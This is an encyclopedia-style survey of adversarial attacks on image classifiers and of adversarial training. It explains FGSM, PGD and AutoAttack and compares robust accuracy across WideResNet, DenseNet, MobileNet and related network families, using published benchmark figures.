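# Adversarial robustness across image-classifier families and in published collections of robust models

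## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda". Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when someone has deliberately made a slight change to the picture. Networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change people hardly notice could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and it can look identical to the original to the human eye (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

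The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images generated afresh as it learns. Researchers have applied it to most kinds of image network and released many of the trained networks' saved weights, or checkpoints. Two such checkpoints can differ in robustness by tens of percentage points. The cause may be the architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect), the size of the network, the training data, the details of the training, or the strength of the test. Telling these causes apart requires being precise about what an attacker may do, what the training does, and what a robustness score counts.

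### Threat models and the perturbation budget

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as all valid images within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. An attack succeeds if it finds an image in that set that the classifier mislabels. Most published work measures the distance in one of two norms.

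The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Take a pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 its red may end up anywhere from 116 to 124, its green from 60 to 68 and its blue from 196 to 204. In whole steps that makes 729 possible colours, which most people would struggle to tell apart. The limit holds for each value separately, so the attacker may move all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture at once. (Papers usually rescale colours to run from 0 to 1, hence the fraction; 4/255 is about 0.0157.)

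The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spread the allowed change over many colour values or concentrate it in a few. With ε = 0.5 on a 32 × 32 picture, the attacker could change every colour value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale, or change a single value by 127.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking and collection of robust models, sets the budgets that most papers now report. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 × 32 pictures in 10 and 100 classes, it uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. A model's score at one budget is a poor guide to its score at another. When Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Grathwohl and colleagues, it still classified 47.97% of the test images correctly at 4/255, but only 9.92% at 8/255.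 Robustness in one norm also carries over only partly to another. Small norm-bounded changes are only a small part of what a real attacker could do to a picture, so Croce and colleagues treat resistance to them as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### How an attack finds the change

Ordinary training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is badly wrong. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, which shows how much a small change in that weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to each colour value of the image, and adjusts the colours to raise the loss. This requires a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network completely.

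The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

```
x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇x L(θ, x, y) )
```

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes to the image, each in the direction that increases the loss, add up to a large change in the output.

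Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

```
x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x(t), y) ) )
```

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step takes a value beyond the budget, the program resets it to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the permitted set.

### Adversarial training, one step at a time

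Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead asked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

```
min     E       [    max      L(θ, x + δ, y)  ]
 θ    (x,y)~D     ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
```

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on an image x with label y. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses θ to make this worst-case loss low on average over the data D. This formulation is attractive because if the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network.

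For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255, seven PGD steps and a step size of 2/255. In an image of a frog, for example, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. Random noise might first move it to 117. The program runs the image forward through the network, compares the output with the label "frog", and runs backward to obtain the gradient for all 3,072 colour values. If the gradient at this value is positive, the value rises by 2, to 119. Every other value also moves by 2, up or down depending on the sign of its own gradient. The program then computes a new gradient for the altered image and takes the next step. If the gradient at this value stays positive, the value rises through 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so projection sets it to 128, where it remains after the seventh.

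Only now do the weights change. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked frog, and the optimiser takes its usual step downhill, exactly as if that picture had come from the dataset with the label "frog". Afterwards it discards the perturbation. When the same frog comes round again the network is a different one, and the attack starts afresh from new noise. (Real training does all this for a batch of images at a time.)

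Danskin's theorem guarantees that lowering the loss at an attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Real networks have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the case for adversarial training with PGD is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD. A rare, much worse point could still exist among the allowed perturbations.

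The number of attack steps used in training affected robustness. Networks trained at a large ε on one-step FGSM images learned to recognise those particular images and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. The widened residual network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same network correctly classified 95.2% of the unmodified images.

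### Why it costs so much

Each PGD step needs a complete forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one ordinary weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that adversarial training with K attack steps needs roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, or eight times for seven steps. In the paper's CIFAR-10 timings, ordinary training took 780 minutes and the seven-step version took 5,418, just under seven times as long. Adversarial training on ImageNet needed more computation than most groups had available at the time; one earlier team had used 128 high-end graphics processors.

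Much of the work on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training tries to use fewer passes. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. Their "free" method uses both gradients and repeats each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can grow, while making correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network correctly classified 46.82% of test images under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for the original seven-step method.

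*Fast is better than free* (2020) found that adversarial training with single-step FGSM works if the step starts from a random point. After six minutes of training, this method gave a CIFAR-10 network 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during training while remaining robust to the single-step attack. The number of attack steps used in training varies between checkpoints, often for budget reasons, and is part of the training recipe, along with the data, augmentation, initial weights, optimiser and length of training.

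### Measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack

Published models come with two main scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every permitted change to an image, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size. An image that the network classifies correctly after one attack may still be vulnerable to another, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates the network's robustness.

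In the guide to the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test a well-known robust model on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 58%, and two stronger attacks with the same budget reduce it to 52% on the same images.

Those two attacks come from AutoAttack, the standard test that Croce and Hein put together so that nobody has to tune an attack by hand for each new model. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

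- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each cut it resumes from the best image so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same stepping with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The loss takes the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a chosen wrong class, then divides it by a gap among the top scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant changes nothing. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
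- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that tips the image into another class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if that change fits within ε.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks only at the scores the network returns, and keeps whatever helps, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. In the *RobustBench* version each attack runs only on the images still standing. Imagine 100 test images, of which the network classifies 80 correctly before any attack:

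| Attack, in order | Images attacked | Images lost | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Targeted FAB | 45 | 1 | 44 |
| Square Attack | 44 | 0 | 44 |

Clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 44%. Both are calculated over all 100 images, so the 20 that the network misclassified before any attack count as errors in both scores. Accuracy under all the attacks together can be lower than under any single attack, because different attacks break different images. One CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang had accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the four attacks separately, in the order of the table, and 29.35% under all of them together.

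Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Changing the attack can also reverse a ranking. Under PGD, the "free" model of Shafahi and colleagues had slightly higher robust accuracy than the seven-step model of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it had 41.47% and the seven-step model had 44.04%.

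### Gradient masking

The largest drops in that survey were mostly due to gradient masking, where a defence leaves an attack without a useful gradient to follow although adversarial examples still exist within the budget. For example, a filter might round every colour to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A small change in colour usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress, even though the network itself is as vulnerable as before.

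*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways this happens and how to attack each. Some defences contain an operation with no usable derivative, like the rounding filter. The attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth approximation, often the identity. Others add randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws. Others run the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop. Seven of nine defences from one leading conference in 2018 relied on such effects, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The attacks did not break adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues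 still had 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, roughly 8/255.

Masking can also be accidental. If a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model's accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but fell to 41.16% under the attack with the rescaled loss. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made plain PGD much more effective.

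Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one; an attack without gradients does better than one with them; an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss; or a larger ε brings no more successes. Some masked models show these signs. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues to 20.44%, while the gradient-based FAB had not broken a single image. Papers had begun to treat passing the checklist as sufficient proof that a defence does not mask gradients. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the list misses some cases of masking.

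### The network families

The min-max objective does not depend on how the network computes its answer. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), accordingly describes adversarial training as applicable to any network design. An architecture family is a group of networks built from the same kind of block. The older families use convolution, in which a small filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs.

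ResNet stacks blocks of two or three convolutions and adds each block's input to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, and gradients have a direct path through dozens of layers. WideResNet uses the same blocks with more channels. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and ten times the usual width.

DenseNet concatenates feature maps, whereas ResNet adds them. Each layer in a DenseNet block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block and contributes a few new channels, so later layers can reuse early features directly.

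MobileNet, a design for phones, splits the convolution into two operations that require less computation. One filters each channel by itself, and the other mixes the channels at each position. From the second version on, its basic block expands the number of channels, filters them, and then reduces the number again.

EfficientNet reuses that expanding block and adds a small unit that strengthens or weakens whole channels depending on the image. Its main idea is to make larger versions by increasing depth, width and image resolution together, at a fixed ratio.

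The vision transformer (ViT) uses self-attention instead of a sliding filter. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of self-attention layers, where each patch combines information from all the others, with weights that depend on the patches' content.

Swin restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring patches, which reduces computation, and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can pass between them. It also merges patches as depth increases, much as a convolutional network shrinks its feature maps.

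XCiT computes attention between channels rather than between patches, so the computation required grows only linearly with the number of patches. Small convolutions pass information between neighbouring patches.

ConvNeXt is a purely convolutional network whose proportions and many details come from transformers. Its block filters each channel separately over a large 7 × 7 area, then increases and reduces the number of channels. It has fewer normalisation and activation steps than a ResNet block.

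After ordinary training, networks from all these families have accuracy at or near zero under a strong attack at the usual budgets. The standard reference point is the ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues list for ImageNet, which has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255. Their ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 drops from 94.78% to 0.00% at 8/255. Robustness differences between families at these budgets therefore become visible only after adversarial training, when each checkpoint also reflects its own training recipe.

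## Residual, wide residual and densely connected networks

Most experiments on architecture and adversarial training use WideResNets. Croce and colleagues' *RobustBench* collection of CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which has entries up to 2024, lists 75 robust models. Of these, 60 are WideResNets, variants of them, or combinations that include one, and none is a DenseNet.

### How the WideResNet became the default

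Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training, because the network has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly. Widening a residual network is an easy way to get one. Mądry and colleagues used a widened ResNet. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that replacing a ResNet with a WideResNet in later work raised robust accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

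Later papers kept using WideResNets so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) chose them for this reason in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They also note that researchers had spent years tuning the usual learning-rate schedule to WideResNets. Another family trained with the same settings may therefore perform worse because of those settings rather than its architecture.

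WRN-34-10, a WideResNet with 34 layers and a widening factor of 10, has three stages of five residual blocks each. Each block has two convolutions, and there are four more convolutional layers outside the blocks. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the feature maps and doubles the number of channels, so the last stage holds roughly three quarters of the weights. Commonly used sizes range from WRN-28-10, with 36 million weights, to WRN-70-16, with 267 million.

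### Depth, width and activation function

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models, mostly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and usually changed one thing at a time. To study size, they varied the depth from 28 to 46 layers and the widening factor from 10 to 20. They trained each network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone, and again with 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. They tested the models with two of AutoAttack's attacks and another strong attack.

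| Network | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-20 | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| WRN-46-10 | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

WRN-46-20 has about seven times as many weights as WRN-28-10 and scores 2.4 points higher without the extra images and 2.7 points higher with them. The extra images raise the smallest network by 7.6 points, which puts it five points above the largest network trained without them. Increasing depth helped slightly more than increasing width for about the same training time. WRN-46-15 scored 0.96 points higher than WRN-28-20 without the extra images and 0.66 points higher with them. Ten repeated runs of WRN-28-10 varied by ±0.23 points, so this small advantage is probably real.

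The activation function is the simple non-linear step that follows a convolution. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. SiLU has no kink because it multiplies each value by a smooth function that ranges from 0 to 1. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.40% without extra data and from 58.41% to 59.54% with it. Smoothness gives the attack used in training a more reliable gradient, but it does not seem to explain the gain by itself, because two other smooth functions, GELU and softplus, performed about the same as ReLU without extra data (50.66% and 50.61%).

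Changes to the training moved the same WRN-28-10 at least as much. One was TRADES, a loss that much of the later work uses:

```
L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · max KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )
                     ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
```

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. The second measures how far an attack can push the network's output probabilities away from those for the unmodified image, and β sets the balance between them. TRADES added 1.1 points. Testing a running average of the weights instead of their final values added about 1.4. Leaving out weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, lowered the score by 5 points, and training with one attack step instead of ten lowered it by 17.

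The final recipe combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and larger batches. A WRN-34-20 trained with it reached 56.86% without extra data, compared with 52.91% for plain adversarial training in the same code. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues had reached 54.39% with the same architecture, after noticing that papers with similar methods often differed in their basic training settings. Results for this one architecture thus differ by up to four points, and the activation function explains perhaps half a point of that. With a WRN-70-16, the recipe of Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them.

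### Less capacity in the last stage

Huang and colleagues (2021) studied how to distribute blocks across the three stages of WRN-34-10. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, trained all 125 resulting networks against ten-step PGD, and tested them with 20-step PGD. The standard arrangement of five blocks per stage (5-5-5) ranked 45th. The best, 9-7-1, has about half as many weights as the standard network. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by around six points, and some of these networks beat others with more than 80 million.

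Narrowing the last stage also improved robustness. With that stage's widening factor cut from 10 to 4, the network had 17 million weights and 54.99% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 52% for the standard WRN-34-10. Removing the last stage lowered accuracy by two points.

Their explanation rests on the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, so that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖. For a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights they derive an upper bound on its expected value:

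```
L ≤ ∏ ( √h(j−1) + √h(j) ) · σ(j),   j = 1 … n
```

Here n is the number of layers, h(j) the width of layer j and σ(j) the standard deviation of its weights. Extra layers add factors to the product and extra width makes the factors larger, so a bigger network may magnify a perturbation more, but it also has more capacity to fit the attacked images. The bound does not explain why the last stage is the right place to cut. According to the bound, narrowing the first stage should also help, but in practice this lowered the measured constant within that stage and not for the network as a whole.

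PGD can overestimate a network's robustness, so the AutoAttack results matter more. The team scaled up the narrow-ended design to 68 million weights, as WRN-34-R, and compared it with a WRN-34-12 of 66 million. Under AutoAttack, the redesign gained 0.85 points with plain adversarial training, 1.63 with TRADES, and 0.60 when both networks had 500,000 extra images. These comparisons are well matched, and the gains are much smaller than the six-point spread in the grid search. They are also smaller than the effect of choosing when to stop training. Robust accuracy on test images often declines late in adversarial training, which researchers call robust overfitting. The WRN-34-12 fell from 49.18% at its best checkpoint to 46.06% at its last.

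### Redesigning the residual block

A different team, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained more than 1,200 networks to study the block itself as well as depth and width. Their clearest result comes from networks as large as WRN-70-16, all trained with TRADES. With the standard block of two 3 × 3 convolutions, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.78%. The team then made four changes:

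- A bottleneck block, which squeezes the channels before the 3 × 3 convolution and expands them afterwards, gave 57.49%.
- Splitting the convolution into parallel groups left accuracy at 57.50%.
- Arranging the convolutions in a hierarchy gave 59.48%.
- Adding a modified squeeze-and-excitation unit, the small unit in EfficientNet that strengthens or weakens whole channels, gave 60.48%.

The models all had between 262 and 270 million weights and used nearly the same amount of computation, so the 3.7-point gain is due to the block. A second attack with a different loss showed a gain of 3.3 points. Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and the difference can be large. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with another loss, and it kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

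Huang and colleagues also found that deep, narrow networks beat wide, shallow ones at equal computation, and that the best depth-to-width ratio was 7:3. Their scaling rule improved ordinary WideResNets by about two points with half the weights. The finished networks reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data and 63.7% with 500,000 external images.

### Design rules, one at a time

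Few of these studies kept the size of the network fixed. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *RobArch*, then compared components under fixed parameter budgets. Later that year, the group published a shorter set of rules, tested more widely, in *Robust Principles* (2023). They started from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and applied the rules cumulatively, using the same fast adversarial training each time and keeping the network at about 26 million weights.

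| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + new stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The rule for depth and width uses the average ratio of channels to blocks over all stages but the last:

```
WD = 1/(n−1) · Σ W(i)/D(i),   i = 1 … n−1
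```

Here n is the number of stages, D(i) the number of blocks in stage i, and W(i) the number of channels in its 3 × 3 convolutions. Peng and colleagues trained randomly sampled networks and found that the most robust tenth had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The first three stages of a ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks with 64, 128 and 256 channels, giving ratios of 21.3, 32 and 42.7, with an average of 32. The revised network has 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels in those stages, giving an average ratio of 9, and a single block in its fourth stage. These results support, on a different dataset, both earlier findings that deeper and narrower networks are better and that the last stage should be small.

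The second rule concerns the stem, the layers before the first block. In a ResNet, the stem shrinks the picture to a quarter of its height and width. The revised stem only halves them, leaves the second halving to the first block, and has 96 channels instead of 64. A transformer-style stem that cuts the picture into non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches did worse than delaying the second halving (31.68% against 33.08%, with each change tried alone on the ResNet-50). The difference disappeared when the patches overlapped as much as possible.

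The other two rules contradict the 2022 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that plain squeeze-and-excitation lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 and that smooth activations helped only under some settings. Peng and colleagues attribute the first disagreement to the reduction ratio r, which sets how much the unit compresses its summary of the channels. They use r = 4 and say the earlier team tested only r = 16. Their CIFAR-10 experiments only partly support this explanation, because larger ratios did worse but the unit still improved a WRN-22-10 by half a point under AutoAttack at r = 16. The disagreement over activations is smaller than it seems, since both teams exempt the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers from weight decay, which the 2022 study found crucial for smooth activations to work.

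On ImageNet the rules had a large effect. With full multi-step adversarial training and AutoAttack at 4/255, ResNet-50 rose from 34.96% to 44.14%. WRN-101-2, a wide 101-layer network, rose from 42.00% to 48.94% despite losing 23 million weights. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the gain depended heavily on size and data:

| Network | Training | Standard design | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Plain adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
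| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WRN-34-12 | 1 million generated images | 62.83% | 65.71% | 2.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

When trained with a million generated images, the redesigned WRN-28-10 matches the robustness of the standard WRN-70-16 with about a seventh of the weights. This is probably the strongest evidence that architecture matters for robustness on CIFAR-10. Little of the advantage remains at the largest size and with more data.

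### Generated images and scale

The last row of the table compares the redesigned RaWideResNet-70-16 of Peng and colleagues with the standard WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues published in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Both were trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from the same kind of generator, but it is less clear whether everything else matches. Peng and colleagues give the number of epochs and the batch size only for the runs with one million images. Their figures for the standard network are identical to those that Croce and colleagues list for the published checkpoint, which suggests that Peng and colleagues did not retrain it.

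The difference of 0.38 points is 38 of the 10,000 test images. If large networks vary between runs as much as Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 did, two runs of the same design would often differ by a third of a point. Clean accuracy is practically equal, at 93.27% and 93.25%. The redesigned network's higher rank is therefore weak evidence that its architecture is better.

The generated images made a far larger difference. They come from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into pictures. Zhao and colleagues attribute the idea to the cost of collecting real photographs. The choice of photographs also affected results. When Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select 500,000 photographs, robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Doubling the set to a million brought no further gain, perhaps because the added photographs resembled CIFAR-10 less. A diffusion model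 trained on CIFAR-10 can produce any number of similar images without an external dataset.

The entries of Croce and colleagues show the effect of generated images on a fixed architecture. The WRN-70-16 from 2020, trained without extra data, has a robust accuracy of 57.14%. A WRN-70-16 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reaches 66.10%, and the one by Wang and colleagues, trained with images from a better diffusion model, reaches 70.69%. Training changed in other ways over those three years, so the images may not account for all of the 13.6-point gain. Still, the WRN-28-10 by Wang and colleagues reaches 67.31%, more than the 2021 network, which has seven times as many weights.

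The top entry in the same list, at 73.71%, is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). It has about a third more weights than WRN-70-16. The same paper's WideResNet-82-8, which is deep but only half as wide, reaches 71.59%. Based on its number of blocks and channels, this network should have around 80 million weights, less than a third of the 267 million in the WRN-70-16 that it beats by 0.9 points. This result is consistent with the preference for deep, narrow networks in the earlier studies, but the two checkpoints come from different research groups, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of shape from that of training. Of the paper's own two networks, the larger has more than four times as many weights and scores 2.1 points higher.

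### DenseNet

DenseNet has had much less attention, although the few direct comparisons favour it. In the 2021 study Huang and colleagues gave a DenseNet-121 the same plain adversarial training as their WRN-34-12. At the best checkpoints the DenseNet had 50.34% under AutoAttack and the WideResNet 49.18%, with clean accuracies of 86.07% and 87.20%. The DenseNet did this with 7 million weights, about a tenth as many. Reducing its last stage helped slightly under PGD, from 54.79% to 55.16%. (The reported AutoAttack gain is less trustworthy, because the table gives exactly the same AutoAttack figures for another, unrelated network.)

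On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues trained both families with the same fast method and tested them with ten-step PGD at 4/255:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 28.72% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 24.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 30.43% |
| DenseNet-161 | 29 | 35.35% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 33.90% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 35.85% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 | 39.65% |

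DenseNet-161, with a clean accuracy of 59.80%, is five points more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar size and about as robust as a ResNet-152 with twice its weights. The redesigned ResNet-50 is four points more robust than DenseNet-161, so the details of a residual network can matter more than the choice between adding and concatenating feature maps. Comparing networks by number of weights also favors DenseNet somewhat, because its layers reuse earlier feature maps. This saves weights but not necessarily computation or memory, and adversarial training needs a lot of both.

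The best-known DenseNet presented as robust uses a defence that failed. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao et al., 2020) replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values are among the k largest, making the layer's output jump. The gradient describes only how the output changes while the same values remain the k largest, so it doesn't account for the jumps and can point an attack in a useless direction.

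An early version of the *RobustBench* ranking by Croce and colleagues lists the DenseNet-121 with this function at 79.28% clean and 18.50% robust accuracy. Square Attack succeeded on this model and FAB failed, which is a sign of gradient masking. The ordinary DenseNet-121 of Huang and colleagues had 50.34% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at practically the same budget, so the DenseNet architecture was not the cause of the low robust accuracy.

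### Architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program tries many ways of connecting layers and keeps those that score best. According to Huang and colleagues' 2021 study, earlier searches for robust networks favoured densely connected cells, which is consistent with DenseNet's good results. These searches also found that putting convolutions on the direct connections between parts of a cell helps when the computing budget is limited.

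Networks found by architecture search have no clear lead over hand-designed ones. Peng and colleagues compare two such networks, each with 33 million weights and trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. RobNet-large-v2 has 47.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, and AdvRush has 52.08%. The standard WRN-28-10, with 37 million weights and trained with the same loss, has 51.79%.

Most searches for robust architectures stay on CIFAR-10 because each candidate ideally needs its own adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. The best design found there may not be the best on another dataset. One remedy is to test every network in a limited search space once and publish the results. Peng and colleagues credit Jung and colleagues (2023) with the first such robustness dataset, which confirmed that architecture affects robustness. The searches mainly vary the connections inside a block and leave depth,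 width and activation function to the designer, although studies of hand-designed networks got much of their improvement from those three choices.

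## EfficientNet, MobileNet and other small networks

Most robustness research uses networks with tens of millions of weights. Phones, cameras and cars often need much smaller ones, and engineers designed MobileNet and the smallest EfficientNets for such devices. Adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, so small networks can be expected to lose more clean accuracy than large ones and gain less robustness. *RobustBench* lists no MobileNets or EfficientNets, so the evidence comes from separate papers that use different training methods and attacks.

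### The loss of clean accuracy

In 2020, a team studying how well robust networks transfer to new tasks trained six quite different architectures on ImageNet. It trained each one both in the ordinary way and adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 3. On a 224 × 224 picture, this budget lets an attacker change every colour value by about 2 steps out of 255. All the networks were trained for 90 epochs with the same learning rate and weight decay, and the adversarial training always used three attack steps.

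Among the larger networks, VGG16 is an older design, a plain stack of convolutions without shortcut connections, and ResNeXt-50 is a ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. ShuffleNet and MNASNet are designed for phones, like MobileNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
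| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% | 66.12% | 11.25 | 15% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% | 65.92% | 11.40 | 15% |
| VGG16 | 73.66% | 56.78% | 16.88 | 23% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26% | 50.05% | 15.21 | 23% |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% | 42.87% | 21.38 | 33% |
| MNASNet | 60.97% | 41.03% | 19.94 | 33% |

The three phone networks lost 18.8 points on average, compared with 13.2 for the three larger ones. But VGG16 lost more points than MobileNet-v2, even though it has about 138 million weights, roughly forty times as many, and needs more computation than any other network in the table.

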